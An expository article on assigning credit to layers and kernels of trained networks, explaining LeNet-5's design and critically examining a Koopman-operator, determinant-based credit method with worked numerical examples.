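# Assigning credit to layers and convolution kernels in trained neural networks, and checking it against their design

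## What does it mean to give credit to a layer or a kernel?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a category, such as "seven" or "cat". Most are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn one array of numbers into another. A training procedure sets the weights from labeled examples, and nobody specifies what each part of the network should compute. Credit assignment gives each component of a trained network (a layer, or a smaller part inside a layer) a number for how much it contributes to the output.

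A component with little credit is a candidate for deletion, and one with much credit is a natural place to look when the network needs a small repair. In *Credit Assignment for Trained Neural Networks Based on Koopman Operator Theory*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) scored LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, with repair and formal verification in mind. They reported that the ranking of its layers fits the purpose of its design. How strongly that agreement supports the scores depends on what the layers compute, what the network's designers said about them, and what "credit" means, since different meanings of the word can give different answers for the same network.

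### One digit on its way through LeNet-5

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5 as the core of a commercial system for reading bank checks. Suppose its input is a handwritten 7. A separate program first scales the digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, puts its center of mass in the middle of a 28 by 28 field, and pads the field with background to 32 by 32. LeCun and colleagues made the margin wide so that the ends and corners of strokes could fall in the center of the area that the highest feature detectors cover.

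The first layer, C1, is a convolution layer. It lays a 5 by 5 grid of weights over a patch of the image and multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it. It then adds up the 25 products, adds a trainable number called the bias, and passes the total through a squashing function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between about −1.7 and 1.7. The grid moves by one pixel and the calculation repeats. A grid 5 pixels wide fits into a 32-pixel image at 28 positions in each direction, so the results form a 28 by 28 array called a feature map. The weights that produce it are called a kernel (many papers say "filter"). For example, a kernel with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right produces large values along the left edge of the 7's stem, where background changes to ink. C1 has six kernels and therefore six feature maps.

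S2 is a subsampling layer, now usually called a pooling layer. It adds the four numbers in each 2 by 2 block of a feature map, multiplies the sum by a trainable coefficient, adds a bias and passes the result through a squashing function. The blocks do not overlap, so each map shrinks to 14 by 14.

C3 applies convolution again, this time to feature maps instead of pixels. Each C3 kernel consists of several 5 by 5 grids, one for each S2 map it uses, and the layer sums their results. Sixteen kernels produce sixteen 10 by 10 maps, which the subsampling layer S4 reduces to 5 by 5, so the 7 is now represented by 400 numbers. C5 turns these into 120 numbers, and F6 turns the 120 into 84. F6 is a dense (or fully connected) layer, in which each unit has a separate weight for every input and no weight is reused.

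The output layer compares the 84 numbers from F6 with ten stored patterns, one for each digit. LeCun and colleagues designed these patterns by hand as stylized drawings on a 7 by 12 grid of −1s and 1s, which is why there are 84 numbers. Each output is a distance between F6 and a pattern, so the network's answer is the digit with the smallest output. The trained network had an error rate of 0.95% on 10,000 test digits.

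| Layer | Output | How the count arises | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, convolution | 6 maps, 28 × 28 | 6 × (25 + 1) | 156 |
| S2, subsampling | 6 maps, 14 × 14 | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| C3, convolution | 16 maps, 10 × 10 | 6 × 76 + 9 × 101 + 151 | 1,516 |
| S4, subsampling | 16 maps, 5 × 5 | 16 × 2 | 32 |
| C5, convolution | 120 maps, 1 × 1 | 120 × (400 + 1) | 48,120 |
| F6, dense | 84 numbers | 84 × (120 + 1) | 10,164 |
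| Total | | | 60,000 |

The six counts add up to the total that LeCun and colleagues give. That total leaves out the 840 numbers in the output patterns, which they kept fixed, at least at first.

### What the designers wanted from each part

LeCun and colleagues thought that a large enough network of dense layers could in principle learn to recognize digits despite shifts and distortions. But they expected it to need a very large number of examples, because it would have to learn near-copies of the same detector for different places in the image. LeNet-5's architecture builds in some of what the dense network would have to learn.

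Each unit in C1 connects to only 25 pixels, its local receptive field. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, and small groups of them fall into a few types such as edges and corners. LeCun and colleagues restricted the fields to force the early layers to extract elementary features, which later layers would combine into larger ones.

All units in a feature map share the same weights because a detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. If the 7 moves two pixels to the right, its feature maps in C1 shift by the same amount and otherwise stay the same. Sharing also keeps the number of free parameters low, which LeCun and colleagues expected to narrow the gap between errors on training images and errors on new ones.

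Their example for subsampling is a 7. If an image has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down, it shows a 7. The exact positions of these features are irrelevant, and possibly harmful, because they vary from one instance to the next. S2 and S4 therefore lower the resolution of the maps to make the output less sensitive to shifts and distortions. A subsampling unit with a small trained coefficient is nearly linear and only blurs its input, but one with a large coefficient behaves like a noisy logical OR or AND.

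S2 and C3 are only partly connected. Six of the C3 kernels take input from three neighboring S2 maps, nine from four maps, and one from all six. LeCun and colleagues did this partly to limit the number of connections, but mainly to break the symmetry between kernels. Kernels with different inputs have to extract different features, which the researchers hoped would be complementary.

These are statements of purpose, and training does not enforce them beyond what the wiring dictates. Training lowers the error at the output by whatever weights achieve that, so whether layers end up in their intended roles has to be tested on trained networks. A credit score that matches the designers' purposes is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people expect, but it is faithful only if it correctly describes what the network computes. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating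 the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, warn against confusing the two, because an explanation can make physical sense to a scientist without being the strategy that the model uses, and the reverse can also happen.

### C5 is a convolution layer in name

C5 is built as a convolution layer with 120 kernels, each made of sixteen 5 by 5 grids. But the maps from S4 are also 5 by 5, so each kernel fits in only one position and yields one number. That number depends on all 400 inputs through 400 separate weights, as it would in a dense layer. LeCun and colleagues kept the "C" because a larger input image would give the kernels room to slide, and the maps would then be larger than 1 by 1. *Kernel-based Translations of Convolutional Networks* (Jones, Roulet and Harchaoui, 2019), which writes the network out as equations, calls C5 fully connected.

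Claims about types of layer depend on how C5 is labelled, because the convolution layers hold 83% of the trainable parameters if C5 is included and less than 3% if it is not. Liang and colleagues report more credit for convolution layers than for dense ones. They refer to two convolution layers, so their comparison counts C5 as dense.

### The LeNet-5 of today

Many networks now called LeNet differ from the 1998 original. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet*, a chapter of an online textbook, keeps the layer widths of 6, 16, 120 and 84 but simplifies most of the rest. It replaces the scaled squashing function with a plain sigmoid, uses average pooling with no trainable parameters, connects every C3 kernel to all six maps, and replaces the hand-drawn patterns with a dense layer of ten outputs. C3 grows to 2,416 parameters and the total to 61,706. A method that scores layers by their weights cannot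 score the pooling layers in this version because they have none, but it could in the 1998 network, where they have 44 trainable parameters.

Jones and colleagues also dropped the incomplete wiring of C3 after comparing it with complete wiring. After 100 passes through the training data, their LeNet-5 classified 99.12% of test digits correctly with complete wiring and 98.68% with the original wiring. The original wiring reached 99.00% after 1,000 passes. The gap is small, but the results are no evidence that the network needs the incomplete wiring, which was meant to break the symmetry.

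Size is a poor guide to which layers matter. In the textbook's network, the two convolution layers hold 4% of the parameters but perform 86% of the multiplications, because each weight is used at every position of a map. The first dense layer, the former C5, holds 78% of the parameters and performs 12% of the multiplications. This layer ranks first by memory and C3 ranks first by arithmetic, but neither ranking shows what would happen to the answer "7" if the layer were different.

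### Credit during training and credit afterwards

The phrase "credit assignment" usually refers to learning. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, explains it with a game of chess, in which the problem is finding the moves that contributed most to winning or losing. One can ask the same question about the neurons behind a single decision, but the survey considers the term most useful for identifying the parameters that contribute most to improving performance. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, also treat it as a problem of learning, and define it as determining how changes in individual neurons and synapses affect a network's output. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) divides the problem into a spatial part, across the network's parameters at one moment, and a temporal part, across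 effects at later steps. An image passes through a network like LeNet-5 only once, from front to back, so only the spatial part applies.

During training, the standard way to assign credit is backpropagation. It computes the derivative of the loss, a number that measures the network's error, with respect to every weight, and training then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. These derivatives show how to change the weights but don't explain what the weights do. At a minimum of the loss, every weight's derivative is zero when averaged over the training data, so this method would assign no overall credit to any weight in a perfectly trained network, even though the network's classifications depend on its weights.

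Liang and colleagues make the same separation and remark that credit in trained networks has received little attention. The problem has been studied more under the name "component attribution", and Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) review a considerable literature on it in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They sort the methods into those that disturb a component, those that compute gradients, and those that fit a simple linear model to the network's behavior. In their notation, a component's score depends on both the component and the input image. A kernel can matter a great deal for an image of a 7 and hardly at all for an image of a 0, so anyone who wants a single ranking for the whole network has to decide how to average over images.

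### Sensitivity, ablation and shares

Credit in a finished network can mean at least three things.

**Sensitivity** is how much the output changes when a component changes slightly. Mamalakis and colleagues define an input pixel's sensitivity as the change in output for a unit change in the pixel, and estimate it with the partial derivative. The same definition works for a number inside a feature map.

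**Ablation** overrides a component and measures the change in the output or in the accuracy. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) clamped an entire feature map to a fixed value and measured how far the network's performance fell. Clamping the map to its average reduced performance more than clamping it to zero. When only one component is ablated, the change in output is that component's leave-one-out score.

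**A share of the output** is a component's portion when a rule divides the output difference among the components. The output difference is the output for the actual input minus the output for a reference input, such as a black image. Integrated gradients, a common rule, changes the reference into the actual input in small steps, averages the output's derivative with respect to the component over those steps, and multiplies this average by the total change in the component. The shares add up to the output difference. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies this rule inside ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier, and sums the shares over all positions of a feature map, which gives one number per kernel and image. The Shapley value, another such rule, averages a component's effect over all the orders in which the components could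 be added to the network.

Sensitivity can differ from the other two measures even in a simple function of one input. ReLU, a common replacement for the squashing function, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses it to build f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the output has no sensitivity to x, but setting x to zero drops the output from 1 to 0. With two inputs, all three measures can differ. The table uses zero as both the ablation value and the reference, and uses integrated gradients to divide the output between the inputs.

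| Function and inputs | Output | Sensitivity | Leave-one-out score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a × b, a = 3, b = 2 | 6 | a: 2, b: 3 | a: 6, b: 6 | a: 3, b: 3 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), a = b = 1 | 1 | a: 0, b: 0 | a: 0, b: 0 | a: ½, b: ½ |

In the product, a has a sensitivity of 2, a leave-one-out score of 6 and a share of 3. Sensitivity is higher for b than for a, while the other two measures are equal for both. The leave-one-out scores sum to 12, twice the output, because removing either factor reduces the output to 0. The last row is the opposite case, and probably the more troublesome one for anyone who wants to delete kernels. Here a and b are like two kernels that respond to the same stroke of the 7. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged because the other is enough to produce it. Two leave-one-out scores of zero would suggest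 that both can be deleted, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

All of these numbers are valid. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares integrated gradients with removing one input at a time. It concludes that single removals better explain each feature in isolation, while integrated gradients better captures the effect of several features together. For a linear function with a reference of zero, the share and the leave-one-out score both equal the weight times the input. Sensitivity is the weight alone, so it can produce a different ranking even in this case.

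Sensitivity also has different units. A share and a leave-one-out score are amounts of output, whereas sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of the component, and the size of that unit can be arbitrary. For example, in a network with ReLU in place of the squashing function, we can multiply one kernel's weights and bias by ten, and divide by ten the weights that the next layer applies to its feature map, without changing what the network computes. The output's sensitivity to that feature map falls to a tenth of its previous value, but the kernel's share and its leave-one-out score (with zero as the replacement) stay the same.

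The choice of reference can matter just as much. Mamalakis and colleagues use the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. When both inputs are zero, the cosine term contributes the entire output of 1, but the derivative is 1 with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂. Ablating either input to zero doesn't change the output, because both inputs are already zero.

Whole layers are harder to compare than kernels. One can remove a kernel and leave the others in its layer running, but the layers of LeNet-5 form a single chain with no way around any of them. If all of C1 is clamped to the values it takes for a black image, the network returns its output for the black image, and the same is true of every other layer. Shares have the same problem. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) points out that under integrated gradients,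 the contributions of all neurons in a layer sum to the effect of ablating all of them, and in a chain that sum is identical for every layer. Both measures can therefore divide credit among the kernels within a layer, but they give every layer the same total. Ranking layers requires a different measure. One is how much accuracy remains after re-initialization, which returns a single trained layer to the random weights it had before training. Another is how strongly the output responds to small changes in a layer as a whole, and Liang and colleagues start from a version of this measure.

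## How does the Koopman method score LeNet-5?

Liang and colleagues replace every layer of a trained network with a matrix and compute the layer's credit from that matrix. Matrices are easier to analyze than layers because they are linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. LeNet-5's layers are nonlinear, mainly because of their squashing functions, so a matrix may be a poor substitute for its layer. The scores can also go wrong if the number computed from the matrix has little to do with the layer's contribution. The work also appeared in 2024 as a letter in *Frontiers of Computer Science*.

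### Describing a nonlinear system with a matrix

The Koopman operator comes from the study of dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule F turns the present state s into the next one. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the rule turns them into 2p and 3q + p². The p² term makes the rule nonlinear. But if we track p² as a third number, the three numbers become 2p, 3q + p² and 4p². Each new number is a weighted sum of the old three, so a 3 by 3 matrix describes the system exactly.

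An observable is a quantity computed from the state, such as p or p². The Koopman operator 𝒦 takes an observable φ and returns another observable, whose current value is the value of φ one step later: (𝒦φ)(s) = φ(F(s)). Kimura and Ohkubo (2026), in *Extraction of linearized models from pre-trained networks via knowledge distillation*, show that this operator is linear for any rule F. But it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of observables, and few systems have a short, self-contained list of them such as p, q and p².

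In practice, researchers choose a finite list of observables, called a dictionary, and collect pairs of states from before and after a step. They then find the matrix that predicts the later observables from the earlier ones with the smallest sum of squared errors. In the simplest version, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), the dictionary contains only the state's coordinates. In the example, these are p and q, so DMD would have to approximate p² with a weighted sum of them. *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* (2026) points out that restricting the operator to a dictionary introduces errors, and that good approximations typically need expressive dictionaries.

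Liang and colleagues use DMD, so their "Koopman operator" for a layer is an ordinary matrix that acts on the numbers entering the layer. The dictionary doesn't contain a constant, so the matrix turns an input of all zeros into an output of all zeros, even if the layer's biases produce something else.

Kimura and Ohkubo's experiments indicate how much the dictionary matters. They trained a dense network with five hidden layers of 20 units on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and it classified 95.88% of the test images correctly. They then kept the first hidden layer, which was linear, and replaced the rest with a single matrix. With a dictionary of 231 functions (a constant, the 20 numbers from the first hidden layer, and all their squares and pairwise products), accuracy was 93.96%. Adding the third-degree products enlarged the dictionary to 1,771 functions and raised accuracy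 to 95.89%, matching the original network. A matrix can therefore substitute well for several nonlinear layers, but these matrices had far richer dictionaries than DMD provides.

### Blocks, and a layer to make their sizes match

The Koopman method first divides the network into blocks, each consisting of one layer or several successive layers. It uses only the inputs and outputs of each block. Someone with a large network can start with a few big blocks and then split the interesting ones. For LeNet-5, Liang and colleagues made each layer its own block.

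Liang and colleagues later feed each block its own output, so the output must have as many numbers as the input. They therefore append a linear layer. For F6, this is a matrix A that turns the 84 outputs into 120 numbers, the size of F6's input. At the end, they undo the effect of A with a second matrix B, which turns 120 numbers back into 84.

They generate B at random, check that it has full rank (as many independent rows or columns as its shape allows), and set A to the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of B, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. If B undid A perfectly, BA would be the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. Liang and colleagues prove that their choice brings BA as close to the identity as possible. For a block with m inputs and n outputs, the remaining distance (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries) is √max(n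 − m, 0).

The distance is positive when a block enlarges its input. Otherwise, the extra layer has room for all the outputs and the distance is zero. The table gives the distances for the layer sizes of the 1998 network, along with the number of snapshots the next step requires.

| Layer | Numbers in | Numbers out | Remaining distance | Snapshots per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, convolution | 1,024 | 4,704 | 60.7 | 2,049 |
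| S2, subsampling | 4,704 | 1,176 | 0 | 2,353 |
| C3, convolution | 1,176 | 1,600 | 20.6 | 2,353 |
| S4, subsampling | 1,600 | 400 | 0 | 801 |
| C5, dense in effect | 400 | 120 | 0 | 241 |
| F6, dense | 120 | 84 | 0 | 169 |
| Output | 84 | 10 | 0 | 21 |

C1 and C3 are the only layers with an imperfect match, and they are also the two convolution layers that the method ranks highest. In C1, the extra layer compresses 4,704 numbers into 1,024, and B cannot recover the lost information.

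A block with one input x and two outputs, 3x and 4x, shows how serious the loss can be. Its true matrix is the column (3, 4), which has length 5. The extra layer reduces the two outputs to one number, and B expands that number into two again. If B is (1, 0), the procedure returns (3, 0), with length 3. If B is (0, 1), it returns (0, 4), with length 4, and if B is (4, −3), it returns (0, 0). All three choices satisfy the theorem and leave the same distance of 1. Averaging over many random choices of B doesn't solve the problem. If their directions are evenly spread, the average approaches (1.5, 2), which is half the true column.

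Liang and colleagues advise users to avoid blocks that enlarge their input, or at least to keep the increase small. But scoring each layer of LeNet-5 separately requires two such blocks.

### Feeding a block its own output

With the sizes matched, Liang and colleagues run the extended block on an input y(0), feed the result y(1) back in to get y(2), and continue to y(2d), where d is the size of the smallest layer in the extended block. They call this step-delay embedding. For F6, d = 84, so each input produces 169 snapshots. DMD then finds the matrix K̃ that best maps each snapshot to the next, y(k+1) ≈ K̃y(k). Multiplying by B removes the extra layer and gives the block's matrix, K = BK̃.

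A block with two inputs and one output, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), illustrates the procedure. Here B is the row (1, 1), so A is the column (½, ½) and BA = 1. The smallest layer holds one number, so d = 1 and each input produces three snapshots. The block maps (3, 1) to 4, and A turns this into (2, 2). The block maps (2, 2) to 4 again, so the third snapshot is also (2, 2). A 2 by 2 matrix with ½ in every position reproduces both steps, and multiplying it on the left by B gives the row (1, 1). This is correct for these inputs because the block adds its inputs when their sum is positive.

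If we add a second starting point, (−3, 1), the sum is negative and the block returns 0. No matrix can now reproduce all the steps, and the best fit is the row (0.62, 1.59). It predicts 3.45 instead of 4 for the input (3, 1), and −0.28 instead of 0 for (−3, 1). The result also depends on the size of the numbers in B, which the theorem does not specify. If B is (10, 10) instead of (1, 1), the same two starting points give the row (0.67, 1.99), because the later snapshots are smaller and count for less in the fit.

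Liang and colleagues justify the number 2d + 1 with theorems by Whitney and Takens. Takens's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, successive values of a single measured quantity are enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system's long-run behavior. It doesn't imply that a matrix fitted to 2d + 1 successive states is a good approximation of the rule that produced them.

These states may also not be relevant. In normal operation, C3 receives feature maps from S2. Here it does so only in the first of the 2d steps, and in the rest it receives its own output after a random matrix has mixed it. Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2024), in *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, also note that a layer acts only once, so there are no natural time steps. They inserted ten new layers in front of the layer they wanted to replace, trained only these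 so that the network's output stayed nearly the same, and used the new layers' successive outputs as the time series.

Aswani and colleagues then measured how well DMD imitated each layer of a dense MNIST network by replacing the layer with the fitted model and measuring classification accuracy. The original network reached 97.2%. Accuracy fell to 66.66% when plain DMD replaced the first hidden layer and to 28.22% when it replaced the last. These figures rose to 92.04% and 95.80% when each state also included the preceding states, up to ten in all, which is delay embedding in the usual sense. The step-delay embedding of Liang and colleagues has a similar name but doesn't combine successive states, so in this respect their fit resembles plain DMD. The comparison is indirect because the networks and the time series differ, and Aswani and colleagues left convolution layers for future work. Still,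 it gives reason to doubt that plain DMD imitates a layer well unless someone has checked.

A layer's matrix can be fitted without a time series. Kimura and Ohkubo point out that the least-squares fit needs only pairs of states, which can come from unrelated inputs, and that the matrix need not be square. One could therefore run many digits through LeNet-5, record C3's inputs and outputs, and fit a 1,600 by 1,176 matrix to them. This would make the random matrices and the repeated feeding unnecessary, and every example would come from the layer's normal use.

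Training gives Koopman methods a more natural time series, because each update of the weights follows from the one before. *Koopman operator theory* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work that analyzes this series to find weights that are "dynamically inert" and could be pruned.

### From sensitivity to credit

Once each block has a matrix, multiplying the matrices in order gives one matrix for the whole network, K = K_m⋯K₂K₁. Liang and colleagues first ask how sensitive K is to changes in one factor, K_i. They assume that all the matrices are square and the same size, n × n.

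Let L be the product of the matrices that act after K_i, and R the product of those that act before it, so that K = L K_i R. If no matrices act after K_i, L is the identity matrix, and likewise for R if none act before it. K and K_i each have n² entries, so the derivatives of every entry of K with respect to every entry of K_i form an n² × n² matrix, the Jacobian. If we list the entries row by row, the Jacobian is the Kronecker product L ⊗ Rᵀ, which is L with each entry replaced by that entry times the transpose of R.

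The next step is to take the determinant of the Jacobian. A determinant, written |M|, is a single number that describes how a square matrix M changes volumes. In two dimensions, a matrix with determinant 3 turns a square of area 1 into a parallelogram of area 3. The determinant is negative if the matrix also reverses orientation, and zero if it flattens the square into a line or a point. Two rules complete the derivation:

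- The determinant of a product of square matrices is the product of their determinants.
- For two matrices of order n, |L ⊗ Rᵀ| = |L|ⁿ|R|ⁿ.

Together they give

|∂K/∂K_i| = ∏_{s≠i} |K_s|ⁿ.

The absolute value of this number is the sensitivity of block i. It contains the determinant of every block except block i itself. Dividing the sensitivities of two blocks cancels everything they have in common and leaves

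sensitivity of i / sensitivity of j = (abs|K_j| / abs|K_i|)ⁿ.

Liang and colleagues then drop the exponent n and write that the ratio of sensitivities is proportional to abs|K_j| / abs|K_i|. They argue that a block with high sensitivity is more affected by the other blocks, and that credit is inversely proportional to sensitivity, as they say it is in backpropagation. Inverting the ratio makes the credit of block i proportional to abs|K_i|, the absolute value of its determinant.

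The inversion is an assumption that the algebra doesn't require. Many other methods give a component more credit when the output is more sensitive to it. The derivation of the sensitivity formula is correct for square matrices, but that doesn't establish whether the determinant measures contribution.

Dropping the exponent preserves the ranking, because a larger determinant remains larger when raised to a positive power, but it changes the proportions. With n = 100, two determinants that differ by 10% give sensitivities that differ by a factor of about 14,000.

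### A network of two blocks

Take two blocks with these matrices, written row by row:

K₁ = [2 1; 0 1], with determinant 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2

K₂ = [3 0; 1 2], with determinant 3 × 2 − 0 × 1 = 6

The network's matrix is K = K₂K₁ = [6 3; 2 3], and its determinant is 12, the product of 2 and 6.

To find the sensitivity of the first block, replace its entries with variables, K₁ = [a b; c d]. The entries of K are then 3a, 3b, a + 2c and b + 2d. Their derivatives with respect to a, b, c and d form the 4 by 4 matrix

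[3 0 0 0; 0 3 0 0; 1 0 2 0; 0 1 0 2].

All entries above the diagonal of the matrix are zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36. This equals |K₂|², which matches the formula for n = 2. The same calculation for the second block gives 2 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 4, which is |K₁|².

| | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 2 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 36 | 4 |
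| Credit in the paper | 2 (25% of the total) | 6 (75%) |
| Credit if the exponent stays | 4 (10%) | 36 (90%) |

The first block is nine times as sensitive as the second but receives a third as much credit. Reversing the order of the blocks produces a different network, with the matrix K₁K₂ = [7 2; 1 2], but leaves both credits unchanged. Liang and colleagues state a theorem that a block's position doesn't affect its sensitivity once its matrix is fixed.

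The example also shows that the method uses images only to fit the matrices. It then gives each block a single score, which is the same for every image.

### Rectangular and singular matrices

The formula assumes square matrices, but no layer of the 1998 LeNet-5 has as many outputs as inputs. The extended blocks are square, but removing the extra layer makes the matrices rectangular again. Every layer score for LeNet-5 therefore depends on extending the determinant to rectangular matrices.

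Liang and colleagues use √|MᵀM| when the matrix M has more rows than columns, and √|MMᵀ| when it has more columns than rows. Both still measure volume. For a single column or row, the score is its length, so the column (3, 4) scores 5. In the ReLU example, the three fitted rows (1, 1), (0.62, 1.59) and (0.67, 1.99) score 1.41, 1.70 and 2.10, although they all describe the same block.

The extension preserves the geometric meaning of the score but not its derivation. For square matrices of the same size, the determinant of a product equals the product of the determinants, but the rectangular versions of the determinant don't follow this rule in general. Credit for rectangular layers is therefore defined by analogy with the square case.

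A layer whose determinant is zero would get no credit. Liang and colleagues interpret a zero as a loss of information in some dimensions and replace the determinant with the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it otherwise leaves unchanged. For example, the matrix [3 0; 0 0] stretches one direction by 3 and shrinks the other to zero, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 0 and its score is 3.

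The paper also suggests a shortcut using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Reducing a block's inputs and outputs to the same number of these directions would make the matrix square from the start, without the extra layer or the rectangular formula. The description of the LeNet-5 experiment mentions the random matrices, so the experiment appears to have used the longer procedure.

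### Why there is no comparison with backpropagation

Liang and colleagues took the idea of differentiating K with respect to K_i from backpropagation, but they consider backpropagation itself unsuitable for trained networks, so they leave it out of their experiments. They object that it works backwards from the output by the chain rule, so a layer's sensitivity depends only on the part of the network between that layer and the output. They also object that its derivatives measure a parameter's effect on the final loss, not a block's contribution to the function of the whole network.

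Neither reason rules out a comparison. For a given value of a layer's output, the derivative with respect to that output does depend only on what comes later. But the derivative with respect to the layer's weights also depends on the layer's input, which depends on everything before it. Backpropagation can also start from any output of the network instead of the loss, as it does for integrated gradients.

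The paper's evidence for the scores consists of the two experiments below. It doesn't include a comparison with ablation, which would have been at least as informative.

### The ranking of LeNet-5's layers

The main experiment uses a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST, with each layer as a block. Liang and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, each time with a new random matrix to match the sizes. They averaged the resulting matrices and computed the credits from the averages, which gives one score per component but no measure of how much scores varied between runs. They don't mention retraining the network from different starting weights, so the ten runs seem to test the procedure's randomness and not whether retrained copies of LeNet-5 would have the same ranking.

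The convolution layers received the most credit, followed by the dense layers and then the pooling layers. Liang and colleagues write that this ranking is consistent with human perception and with the purpose of the network's design. They present it as easier to interpret than the feature maps for an image of a 5, which they find hard to recognize after the first convolution layer.

The paper shows the credits as bars without numerical values. The length of a bar is "only an abstract illustration after processing the actual data", and components with close values share a rank. The paper doesn't explain the processing or say how close two values had to be to share a rank. A reader can see how the layers rank but can't tell whether a convolution layer has twice the credit of a dense layer or a million times as much. Nor can a reader tell which equal bars stand for equal scores.

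The figure includes a bar for each kernel in the two convolution layers, but it is less clear how the method computes them. The method defines a block as one or more successive layers, and the derivation multiplies the matrices of successive blocks. The kernels of C1 act in parallel on the same image, so they aren't factors in that product. One could treat each kernel as a small block with its own feature map as the output, but the paper doesn't give a separate rule for kernels. It also reports no test that removes kernels to check whether those with longer bars matter more.

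Changes in size could also explain the ranking of layers, and the experiment can't rule this out. In LeNet-5, only the convolution layers enlarge their input, and the pooling layers reduce theirs to a quarter. Size affects both the matching step and the formula for the score. Separating the effect of size from that of layer type would require a network in which some convolution layers preserve or reduce the size of their input. It would also help to measure how well the matrices imitate the layers. For example, Liang and colleagues could have replaced each layer with its fitted matrix and reported the accuracy, as Aswani and colleagues did for their network.

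### Weights for individual pixels

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the feature maps may not directly confirm the kernel credits. They offer further support from a second experiment on a dense network with layers of 81, 128, 64, 24 and 10 units, also trained on MNIST. To keep the pictures simple, they reduced the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 9 by 9 with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region.

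Liang and colleagues again fitted a matrix to each layer and averaged over ten runs with new random matrices. This time they used the product K of all the matrices, which has 10 rows and 81 columns. If the output is approximately y = Kx, the entry in row i and column j is the weight that pixel j has in the output for digit i. They displayed these weights as heat maps next to sample digits, and report that the weights pick out the main pixels of the digits, in agreement with human recognition. They think this shows that the linear approximation is valid and makes the credits convincing "to great extent".

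If the heat maps look as described, the fitted matrices have retained some information about where each digit's strokes usually fall, since a completely failed fit would probably produce noise. But a single matrix fitted directly to the images and their labels, without the network, would also give weight to pixels where strokes are common. Resemblance to a digit therefore makes the weights plausible but doesn't show that they reflect what the network computes.

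A more direct test would classify the test digits with K and count how often it agrees with the network. Even high agreement would support only the product of the matrices, and many different sets of factors have the same product. In the two-block example, doubling every entry of K₁ and halving every entry of K₂ would leave K and every pixel weight unchanged, but the determinants would change from 2 and 6 to 8 and 1.5, reversing the ranking of the blocks. The pixel experiment therefore can't confirm the credits of individual layers. It also can't test the LeNet-5 ranking, because its network has no convolution kernels or pooling layers.

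## Does a determinant measure contribution?

One way to test a credit score is to apply it where the right answer is known, for example to two versions of a network that give the same output for every image. Liang and colleagues don't report such tests. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, apply its formulas to small examples and to the dimensions of LeNet-5. Most of them take a layer's matrix as given, so the problems they reveal come from the determinant and would remain even if the fitting worked well.

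### One network, two rankings

In a ReLU network, we can rescale whole layers as well as single kernels. If two successive layers have no biases, we can double all the weights of the first and halve all the weights of the second without changing the function the network computes. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, and the halved weights in the second layer cancel this.

If the first layer is doubled and the second is halved, the matrices fitted to their inputs and outputs change in the same way. When both layers have ten inputs and ten outputs, the first determinant rises by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the second falls by the same factor, so the ratio of their credits changes by a factor of about a million. Much smaller adjustments have large effects in wider layers. With 1,000 inputs and outputs, scaling a layer up by 1% multiplies its determinant by about 21,000.

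This symmetry of ReLU networks is well known. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used it to argue against the theory that networks perform well on new data when their loss changes little around the trained weights. They showed that rescaling can make the loss change arbitrarily sharply without changing the network's function. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) gives the general rule that scaling the layers by any positive factors preserves the function if the product of the factors is one.

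Because of this symmetry, *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) requires a score to lead to the same choice of units to remove in any two ReLU networks that compute the same function. Asiaee rescaled individual units by factors between 0.01 and 100 and tested a method that prunes the units whose outputs vary least. The sets of units kept before and after rescaling had an overlap of 0.35 (the units in both sets divided by the units in either), about what random selection would give. With a second score, a unit's variance times the squared length of its outgoing weights, exactly the same units were kept before and after rescaling.

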